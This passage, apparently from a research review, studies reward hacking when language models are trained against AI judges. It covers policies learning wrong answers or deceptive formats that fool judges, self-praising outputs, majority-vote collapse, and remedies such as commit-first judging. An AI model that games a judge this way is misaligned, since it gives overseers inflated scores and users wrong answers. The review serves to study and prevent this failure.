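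The panel did worse still as a training reward. During training, the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%, while accuracy stayed the same. Training against a panel therefore seems to push the policy toward errors that convince models in general.

Zhou also trained the Qwen policy with the Llama model as its only judge, which tests more directly whether separate weights help. The gap after training was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs. This is smaller than with self-judging, but most of it may have existed before training. Llama accepted 48% of the untrained policy's wrong answers, which at an accuracy near 0.2 could alone produce a gap of up to 0.38. A judge from another family can therefore leave a large gap, but this result is weak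 evidence that training widened it.

### The same experiment with Gemma

Zhou then used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge in five runs on GSM8K. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy, the gap grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether the policy learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses in a short run depends partly on chance, and one run without reward hacking is poor evidence that a set-up is safe.

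The verdicts of an unchanged Qwen3-4B judge, which had played no part in training, distinguished the inflated runs from clean ones. The judge accepted 35% of the wrong answers before training, 62% and 64% after two of the inflated runs, and 31% after a clean one.

Gemma's outputs grew longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to over 40% in the inflated runs. Qwen's accepted errors, by contrast, had become shorter. Wang also found no pressure toward longer answers with Qwen policies. Wrong answers that fooled the Qwen2.5-3B judge averaged 124 tokens, and those that did not averaged 146.

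Most of the errors are ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In an example from Wang's study, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28 but gives the total as 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepts the answer.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if it was uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The version that worked required the judge to write down its own answer before using the policy's answer, which was still visible in the prompt, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. This lowered the false-positive rate to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in the sample of 128 problems.

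A stricter version hides the policy's answer completely while the judge solves the problem. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after self-judged training. The judge's solution works much like an answer key, and the policy can't influence it because none of the policy's text is in the prompt when the judge writes it.

| How Qwen3-4B's trained answers were judged | Wrong answers accepted | Sample |
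|---|---|---|
| The model scores the answer it is shown | 0.906 | Full test set, seed 0 |
| Three model families must all accept it | 0.55 | Full test set, seed 0 |
| The judge is told to recompute and reject if unsure | 0.719 | 128 problems |
| The judge commits to an answer first | 0.012 | 128 problems |
| The judge solves the problem without seeing the answer | 0.010 | Full test set |

The reason for the low rate is simple. Suppose the judge's committed answer doesn't depend on the policy's. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge has arrived at the same wrong answer, so the judge must have been wrong as well:

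$$f \le 1 - s$$

Here $s$ is the judge's accuracy when it solves the problems itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them, which gives a ceiling of 0.07. The measured rate was well below that because two wrong solutions rarely end in the same number. Strictly, $s$ should be the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, which are likely to be harder than average.

When Zhou used this blind solving as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, counting those from before and after training. With Gemma as the policy and Qwen3-4B as the solver, the rate of accepting wrong answers stayed near 0.005 in all three runs. However, the policies' accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat, and it had changed little when they were trained with the answer key.

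In this experiment, whether the policy's text could sway the judge mattered more than whether the judge had separate weights. When a Llama judge, which had separate weights, scored the Qwen policy's answers in the ordinary way, there was a gap of 0.40. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems first and then judged a policy that had started from its own weights, there was almost no gap.

### How much of the remedy is extra reasoning

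The committing judge probably had more room to reason than the ordinary judge, which may explain part of the drop from 0.719 to 0.012. Zhou attributes the drop to commitment alone and describes the two judges as the same model seeing the same answer. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B solves 20% to 30% of these problems, but the committing judge wrote down the correct answer 97% of the time, which it could hardly have done without working the problems out. The ordinary judge had to return a structured verdict of at most 256 tokens, and Zhou describes the instruction to recompute as an addition to that judge's prompt.

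If the recomputing judge had the same limit, Zhou's evidence that the visible answer influenced it becomes much weaker. The argument runs as follows. A judge that solves 93% of problems independently can't have a false-positive rate above 0.07, and this one had 0.719. The excess, $\Delta = 0.649$, must come from the influence of the policy's answer. A standard inequality turns it into a minimum amount of information that the judge's answer $S$ must carry about the policy's answer $A$, given the question $Q$:

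$$I(S;A \mid Q) \ge 2\Delta^2 \approx 0.84 \text{ nats} \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

The calculation depends on the 93%, which the model achieves only with reasoning. If the judge could solve only 30% of the problems, the ceiling would be 0.70, and higher still on the problems the policy had already got wrong. A rate of 0.719 would then not prove influence, because the judge might miss wrong answers simply because it couldn't solve the problems.

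The experiment therefore combines at least two changes. The judge commits to an answer before comparing it with the policy's, and it probably reasons at length while the policy may not. Zhou doesn't report the control needed to separate these effects, which is a judge with the same token budget that sees the policy's answer and may reason freely without committing to its own first.

The programming problems offer a fairer comparison because both the policy and the judge could reason. Here Zhou selected answers instead of training on them. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs per problem, and the judge picked the one it rated highest. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, its pass rate for the selected programs exceeded their true pass rate by 0.378. The gap fell to 0.227 when the judge committed to its own solution before judging. This 40% reduction is worthwhile but much smaller than on GSM8K,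 where the gap nearly disappeared. Even this comparison slightly favours the remedy, because the judge could use up to 24,576 extra tokens to write its own solution.

The benefit was smaller still in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which tested ten judges on questions about visual material, with persuasive explanations attached to the answers. Having the judges answer each question before judging increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to decide conservatively increased it by 25%. The effects varied considerably between judges.

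Reasoning probably explains a large part of Zhou's result, although the published evidence doesn't show exactly how much. The exact share may not matter much to a developer with computing power to spare, because having the judge solve the problem first uses the extra reasoning in a way that the policy can't influence. It matters more for the claim that changing the order of steps is enough to make a judge reliable.

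### Whether it happens when the policy can reason

When Zhou allowed reasoning on GSM8K, the gap was only 0.086, compared with the headline gap of 0.736. Most of the difference arises because a policy that gets nine problems in ten right leaves few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The headline figure is therefore not a good estimate of the gap for a modern model on easy maths.

However, allowing reasoning doesn't remove the problem on tasks that remain hard. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, the gap grew from 0.20 with a single program to 0.588 with the best of 16, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. On problems from AIME 2024, Ministral-3-8B reached a gap of 0.348 when it selected among 16 of its own answers. That figure is less certain because about a third of those answers had no readable final result.

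Simonds and colleagues found on their arithmetic puzzle that the wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B rejected so many programs that the gap for the best of 16 was −0.106. With a lenient prompt, the gap on the same programs was 0.722.

Wang provides the closest replication with actual training. The policies wrote full solutions to GSM8K problems, and GRPO trained them for at least 150 steps against frozen judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. An answer counted as accepted if it scored above a threshold that 80% of correct answers had met before training. The table shows results for some of the twelve combinations on 200 new problems.

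| Judge | Policy | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.29 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.24 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.14 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.17 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.17 |

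Acceptance rose in all eleven combinations for which Wang recorded it, but accuracy did not improve by more than four points on average in any of the twelve. With the weaker judges, accuracy fell sharply, a worse result than any in Zhou's runs. This fall also raised the ceiling on the gap as training went on. When Wang used correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so using the judge did prevent some real learning in that case. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, within the margin of error.

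Wang's models are small by current standards, but the effect also appears in much stronger ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths. The model could reason privately before writing its solution. A weaker frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the visible solution, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then declined while the reward kept rising. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. Adding an opponent that gave the judge short critiques raised the peak from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near its peak for longer.

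This policy learned something from the judge before starting to exploit it. Without an answer key, though, nobody could have told from the reward when to stop training.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Committing first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In Zhou's programming experiment, it raised the gap for the best of 16 from 0.588 to 0.637 when Qwen3-1.7B was the judge, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. When the larger judges committed first, the gap was 0.308 with Qwen3-4B and about the same with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, at 0.227 and 0.225. The pattern was much the same when Zhou required the judges to commit to a complete program instead of a sketch of an algorithm, so the use of sketches alone doesn't explain the failures.

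*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy on four small Python tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round, for a total of 96, and the best two from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted a program as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Two of the tasks were too easy for anything to go wrong, so the findings come from the other two.

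One of these tasks was to merge overlapping intervals. With an ordinary judge, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in another were gamed. They merged intervals such as 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge described what the responsible line did and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge committed to its own solution first, no programs were gamed in either run.

In the other task, reading durations written as text, the number of gamed programs instead rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed input, so the search favoured programs with the same fault. In one run, the programs' final score was 0.99 on the visible tests but 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's own solution. In the other run, the hidden-test score recovered to 0.958.

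Gozel suggests having the judge solve each task a few times beforehand and checking its solutions against hidden tests. This costs pennies and correctly flagged the duration task, which Opus 4.8 failed all three times. The check is less convincing for the interval task, which Opus 4.8 solved only once in three attempts. At that rate, it would commit to a correct solution in two separate runs only about one time in nine, so luck may have contributed to the perfect result. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the same task all three times and, as an ordinary judge, accepted only four gamed programs, so a stronger model is not always the better judge for a given task.

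The study is small, and Gozel has a commercial interest in the subject because Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. Gozel also inspected the standard judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation packages. The remedy could apply to 24 of these prompts, but none used it. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the answer visible, which is close to the version that failed in Zhou's test.

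Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe the same limit mathematically. They treat a judge without an answer key as a hidden solver that works out an answer and accepts whatever matches it. If $c$ is the chance that the judge's answer is right and $\rho$ the chance that it matches a given wrong answer, then a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one with probability

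$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$$

where ties count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the judge is useless if it agrees with wrong answers as often as it finds the right one. Claude Sonnet solved 27% of a set of five-option research maths questions, barely more than guessing would, and its AUC as a judge was 0.49. On factual questions, where it solved 57%, the AUC was 0.74.

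Zhou's results show that a model that solves problems well doesn't necessarily judge answers well. A model that can solve 93% of the problems should be able to reach an AUC of about 0.96, but the ordinary judge accepted 96.5% of correct answers and 90.6% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.53. Having the judge commit to its own answer first closes most of that gap. Lin and colleagues found something similar in 2025: giving each judge its own answer as a reference strengthened the previously weak link between how many problems a model solved and how well it judged.

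The formula also suggests why the remedy may fail when the policy becomes better than its judge. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the new problems, and the policy it judged soon passed that level. If this judge had committed to its own answer first, it would have rejected correct answers to most of the problems it couldn't solve, and rewarded wrong answers that matched its own.

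The remedy also works only when the judge can match the answer against its own. Two correct solutions to a maths problem end in the same number, but two good essays may have little in common, so writing its own essay first doesn't give the judge a definite standard for comparison. Most of the self-rewarding runs in earlier sections trained on open-ended instructions of this kind. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests before it sees the answer, but has not tried either.

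## Theory of what a self-rewarding loop converges to

A judge that reads and grades an essay is hard to describe with an equation, so the papers that prove results about self-rewarding study simpler rewards. These favour answers to which the model already assigns high probability or answers that match its other samples. The results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the papers define success differently. One paper proves that the loop overcomes a poor starting model, while others prove that it converges to the answer the starting model gave most often.

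### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y \mid x) = \ln \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Nothing in the loop evaluates what the answer says. In each round the model writes $n$ pairs of answers, and a squared-error version of DPO fits the next model to the differences in reward. With unlimited data, minimising that loss gives

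$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

The update raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40% gives them 98.9% and 1.1% after one round, whether or not the more likely answer is right.

How well this works with limited data depends on how confident the model is at the start. Fu and colleagues measure this with $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of $1/\pi_0(y_0^* \mid x)$, where $y_0^*$ is the starting model's most likely answer. A model that always gives its top answer a probability of one half has $\kappa_0 = 2$, and one that spreads its probability almost evenly over $M$ answers has $\kappa_0 \approx M$. For a single round, they construct a hard case in which every possible algorithm fails at least this often, ignoring constants and logarithmic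 factors:

$$P\big[\pi_1(y_1^* \mid x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big] \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \ln|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. Failure means the updated model gives its top answer a probability of one half or less. The bound describes a worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary models fail after one round. But $\kappa_0$ grows quickly with answer length. If no token in a 100-token answer has a probability above 0.9, $\kappa_0$ is at least $0.9^{-100}$, or about 38,000.

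After $T$ rounds, the main theorem gives an upper bound:

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The number $\delta$ sets how close to certainty the model must come. The number $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero, that the ideal update is among the models training can reach, and that $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Using four times as many pairs per round halves the bound. The term $B_T$ captures the dependence on the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

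Despite this exponential fading, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and $B_T$ can't be larger than $A$. Fu and colleagues explain the success of repeated rounds with a case in which $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is much larger than $1/\sqrt{c}$, but their own definition rules this out. The bound also isn't useful until $n$ is well above $1/c$, which for the 100-token answer means far more than 38,000 pairs per round.

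The more important limit is that the theorem defines improvement as the model becoming more certain of its own top answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that answers every question with 0, with complete certainty, has $\kappa = 1$, the best possible value, and never fails by this definition. The result therefore offers no protection against confident errors, although Fu and colleagues call it a theoretical safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

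### Why the most common answer wins

Majority voting is a similar reward that researchers have tested more widely. It drives the policy toward its most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong, as the proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* states.

Suppose, for example, that a question has two possible answers, the model samples three times, and each sample is wrong 60% of the time. A wrong answer is in the majority unless both of the other samples are right, which happens 16% of the time, so its average reward is 0.84. A right answer is in the majority unless both of the others are wrong, which happens 36% of the time, so its average reward is 0.64. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely, which widens the gap in reward.

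| Probability of the wrong answer | Average reward if wrong | Average reward if right | Average reward overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives the general formula. If an answer has probability $p$, one update changes its log-odds on average in proportion to

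$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one half and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1, so the policy moves toward its current majority answer and then stops changing. With groups of three, GRPO multiplies $F$ by $\sqrt{2}$, which changes how fast the policy moves but not where it ends up. Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove a version of this result for more than two answers in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* In their model of a single question, almost every starting policy ends up favouring the answer that was most common at the start, unless something in the training keeps the policy spread across answers.

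Convergence to the majority answer can still raise accuracy a lot. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven out of ten questions and 40% of the time on the other three, its accuracy is 54%. If it then settles on its majority answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%, the same as a majority vote of the starting model. The reward is by then 1 on every question, so the model can't learn anything more from it.

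Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Accuracy rose from 35.4% to 48.1% in 200 steps, close to the 50% that the argument predicts.

### Runs that gained and then collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues found larger gains on new problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting roughly doubled its accuracy on three competition-maths tests, on each of three training sets. On two of the sets, it matched training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked at around 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At its peak, the model reached about 75% of the final performance of training with correct answers. By step 1,200, it answered "1" to every prompt.

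The collapse depended on the training questions and on how the labels were produced. When the team trained the model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it came to give the same answer every time to nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. Accuracy also stayed high over three passes through the easiest third of DAPO, whether the team chose those problems with an answer key or by how much the untrained model agreed with itself. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed when trained on all of DAPO but not when trained on the easy third. Shafayat and colleagues caution that longer training on the easy third might still cause a collapse.

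In another comparison, the team took majority votes from the starting model once, before training, and used them as fixed labels. Training was much more stable, and accuracy reached a similar level. The fixed labels would also have included the starting model's wrong majority answers, so those errors alone can't explain the collapse. When the labels change during training, they can drift toward a common answer along with the policy.

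Rahman and colleagues saw what looked like a different case when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions, using a vote over 16 sampled answers to each. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846 the model was giving 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. In two published examples, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed, but answered 0 both times. The model could still do the science, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

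### Why many questions can end up with one answer

The single-question argument doesn't predict this. If each question moved toward its own majority answer, accuracy would level off at that of the majority vote instead of falling far below it, and the questions wouldn't all end up with the same answer.

Ding's explanation, published in October 2026, is that the questions affect each other because one network answers them all. In a simplified model, each question has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them for question $i$ are

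$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ affects every question with strength $\lambda$. The parameter $v$ could be a general preference for a certain number or format. With $N$ questions, each $u_i$ gets $1/N$ of the training signal, but $v$ gets a signal from every question.

At first the signals to $v$ cancel out, because different questions favour different answers. Random sampling then tips $v$ slightly one way. While enough questions are undecided, this small shift makes the next shift in the same direction larger. With three samples per question, a question counts as undecided if its leading answer has a probability below about 79%. Questions that are more certain than that resist the shift. The outcome depends on whether the questions become certain before the shared preference grows large enough to change their answers. A larger training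 set slows the first process and not the second, so collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the initial random tip, $F(a)$ is the push from the earlier formula at the starting log-odds $a$, and $F^*$ is the largest possible push. Models that start out less certain have a smaller $F(a)$ and collapse with fewer questions.

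In Ding's simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and leading answers that started at 62%, the threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the threshold from 5,750 questions to 60. Batch size mattered much less, since a 16-fold increase only about doubled the threshold.

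Ding also trained small Transformers to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. An ordinary network often collapsed to one answer, especially when there were more questions or the network started out less certain. A version whose structure cancelled any shared preference never collapsed, but adding a shared preference back made it collapse. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the collapse in these networks.

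The theory is much weaker at predicting when a real network will collapse. Ding's best predictor used measurements from the untrained network and was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One kind of network that should be safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding tested no pretrained language models.

Results from language models fit the general pattern, but no single number of training problems separates stable runs from collapses. Ding cites a study by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in which training was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Yet Shafayat and colleagues trained on 919 competition problems for ten passes without a collapse, and training also stayed stable on the easy third of DAPO, which contains nearly 6,000 problems. The starting model's confidence could explain why those runs stayed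 stable, as the formula suggests, but nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a language model to check.

### What exploration preserves

Hwang and Hwang (November 2026) study how much exploration a loop needs to avoid collapsing onto one answer. Exploration here means any training term that keeps the policy spread over several answers. They first analyse a term of strength $k$ that pulls the policy toward giving all $n$ possible answers equal probability. In this case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it.

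- If $k$ is below $1/n$, every stable policy strongly favours one answer.
- If $k$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, the policy always ends up giving all answers equal probability.
- Between these values, the starting policy determines the outcome.

For ten possible answers, the two limits are 0.10 and about 0.28. The upper range prevents collapse but leaves the model with no preference at all, which isn't useful. A bonus for rare answers is more practical. An answer that makes up a share $s$ of the group gets an extra reward of $-b\ln s$, where $b$ is the size of the bonus. Near collapse, a typical group of $G$ samples contains $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other. The leading answer earns 1 more from the vote, and the other earns $b\ln(G-1)$ more from the bonus. The bonus therefore prevents collapse when

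$$b > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.514 if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Near collapse the rewards vary little, so the division magnifies the reward for agreeing. A bonus added after the division isn't magnified, so it has to be two to three times as large.

The 128-problem experiment confirmed that the placement of the bonus matters. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the initially undecided problems had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to 2% or less in all six runs, while adding it after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed.

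| | Untrained | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model picks the best of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated almost all of the gain in single-answer accuracy. When a separate scoring model picked the answer, the untrained model did best, so training had lost something useful even with the bonus. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a single question, that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order. Such exploration can delay or prevent the model from committing to the wrong answer, but it can't make the right answer the most likely one if it wasn't already.

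Ding found a related limit with several questions. A bonus for balanced answers across the training set stopped the small Transformer from giving the same answer to every question. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on another balanced pattern unrelated to the task.

### Which results conflict

The observed collapses don't contradict Fu and colleagues' theorem, because a policy that has collapsed onto one answer is fully confident and so satisfies the theorem while getting almost everything wrong. The early gains are also consistent with convergence to the majority answer, since that convergence raises accuracy on questions where the majority answer is correct.

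The single-question theory conflicts with the collapses because it predicts that accuracy will level off, whereas accuracy fell. The experiments are evidence against its assumption that questions train independently. Fu and colleagues' theory similarly assumes an ideal update that sharpens the answer to each prompt separately, but a gradient step in a real network changes the answers to many prompts at once.

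There is also some direct evidence against using confidence as a reward. Rahman and colleagues tested self-certainty, which rewards the model for being sure of each next token. Accuracy collapsed in every setting. Self-certainty differs from the log-probability of the answer, but it is the closest test among these experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable on maths with majority voting, collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

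Two of the experiments gave opposite results for the same model. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reports that majority voting raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 47.0% to 51.0% on a maths benchmark, almost as much as GRPO with correct answers, which reached 51.8%. Rahman and colleagues report that the same model got worse at maths under majority voting. They trained on the same 1,024 problems many times, whereas the earlier paper's settings specify a single pass, so the earlier run may have ended before a decline, though neither paper tests this explanation.

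The starting model's training also matters. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, only models specialised in maths improved under majority voting. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B also did so once the team had trained it on worked reasoning, and it improved more if they had first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of maths text. After such training, the right answer may more often be the model's most common one, as the single-question theory requires.

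### From agreement to written verdicts

A judge that writes an evaluation can change where the loop ends up, because it can favour a rare answer where majority voting would favour the most common one. If a frozen judge reliably preferred the right answer, training could make that answer dominant even if the policy initially gave it only 10% of the time. A wrong answer that convinces the judge could spread in the same way. After training, Zhou's judge accepted about 97% of correct answers and 91% of wrong ones, which slightly favours correct answers on average. But it accepts some wrong answers every time, and the policy can settle on these because they earn as much reward as correct ones.

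Fu and colleagues' error rates are for written scores, so they don't apply to a reward based on log-probability. CREAM's reward is closer to that kind, since it compares an answer's log-probability under the current model with its log-probability under the initial one. Without softened labels, the CREAM loop lost almost 12 points of accuracy in five rounds, so basing the reward on the model's own probabilities doesn't in general keep a loop from getting worse.

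Ding's account of shared parameters probably also applies when a judge gives the reward, and the problem could be worse if the judge is biased. Under majority voting, training on different questions initially pushes a shared preference in opposite directions, so the collapse has to start by chance. If a judge overrates length or self-praise, training on every question pushes the policy in the same direction from the first step. The critical number of questions would then no longer apply, and the policy might learn the habit from a small training set. Ding didn't test this, but it fits the run in which three-quarters of the policy's answers came to contain claims about their own quality.

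A written judge should be better than majority voting at catching the failure in Rahman and colleagues' science run, provided it reads the working as well as the final answer. Majority voting compares only final answers, so it can't detect the contradiction in a solution that calculates 68.4 grams and then answers 0.

Exploration would still keep alternatives available without identifying the right one, but developers would have to retune the amount of exploration for each judge. Hwang and Hwang calculated how much more exploration it takes to undo a collapse when GRPO's division applies only to the reward. The factor was 2.07 for majority voting and 6.55 for the very similar reward based on agreement with another sample.

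## Training against a frozen copy or a different model as judge

A judge with frozen weights can't drift or learn to give higher grades, so its scores stay comparable over time and the policy trains toward a fixed target. But freezing the judge doesn't make it accurate on the answers the policy learns to write.

### The argument for freezing

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a frozen judge in work on chemistry. Their policy translates between molecules and descriptions, or between the ingredients and the product of a reaction. A good translation should let a model recover the original, so the reward for an output $y$ is how likely a frozen copy of the starting model is to reproduce the input $x$ from it:

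$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i},\, y)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the input's $L$ tokens, $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\phi$ is the frozen weights.

Kong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning copes badly with a changing reward. If an output earns more than a similar one did earlier, the algorithm can't distinguish an improvement in the output from a change in the judge. A frozen judge also serves as a control variable, since by construction gains can't come from two models changing together. But Kong and colleagues didn't run a version with a judge that changed during training, so their experiments don't show that freezing made training more stable.

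In the iterative version, the model trained in one round becomes the frozen judge for the next round, which trains translation in the reverse direction. This keeps the target steady within a round and lets the judge improve between rounds, but scores aren't comparable across rounds.

The policy can still exploit this reward when input and output are both chemical formulas, by copying the input so that the judge can easily reproduce it. Kong and colleagues saw this mostly when the policy had to work out a reaction's ingredients from its product. They blocked the copying with a program that checks whether the output consists of several distinct, valid chemicals. With the check, the policy named exactly the right ingredients 32.3% of the time, compared with 15.7% without it and 31.1% before reinforcement learning.

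### A frozen copy of Qwen as judge

Simonds and colleagues provide more detailed evidence, because a program could check their policy's answers. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the policy combines given numbers to reach a target, for example $(7 \times 3) - 2$ to make 19. The judge, a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, saw only the tagged answer and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under each of the four grading prompts. Under three of them, the share it rejected later fell sharply, as the policy found deceptive formats and misleading calculations that the judge accepted. The reward then diverged from the true success rate. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers. The policy improved by about 20% over the starting model, about the same gain as when the program supplied the reward, and its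 answers grew longer at a similar rate in both cases.

The judge's weights were fixed, so training could not change how it graded, and it had no access to the policy's reasoning. Only the text between the tags could have caused the failures, so a policy can exploit a judge even when the two don't share weights during training. However, the judge began as a copy of the policy, so the two may have started with the same blind spots.

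The fourth prompt's success depended on the checking program, even though that run didn't use the program as the reward. The team tried to minimise false positives when writing the prompt, and they could count those only because they had the program. On a task without one, they would have seen the reward rise under the bad prompts too, with no sure way to pick the good one.

On a set of simple integration problems, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both around 10%. The false-positive rate rose gradually as the policy's accuracy improved. Simonds and colleagues attribute this mainly to a fall in the number of wrong answers that the judge rejected, though it could also be the start of exploitation. In a hypothetical example, the judge accepts 10 out of 100 wrong answers. If the policy then learns to solve 50 of the 90 problems whose answers the judge had rejected, the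 judge accepts 10 out of 50 wrong answers, so the rate doubles without the policy fooling the judge any more often. Some of the apparent false positives were also correct answers in a format that the program couldn't read.

The harder test was the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. After training on 9,000 generated problems, the policy levelled off at 43%. The team describes this as an 8% improvement and as better than GPT-4o's 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, so the improvement is less than two problems and the lead over GPT-4o is a fraction of one problem.

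With GPT-4o as the judge, a policy reached 67% and was still improving when Simonds and colleagues stopped training to save money. The better judge may not explain this result, because the policy was also different. It was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model, and it started at 50%, above where the other policy finished. The team also reports that GPT-4o resisted exploitation regardless of the prompt, but gives no figures.

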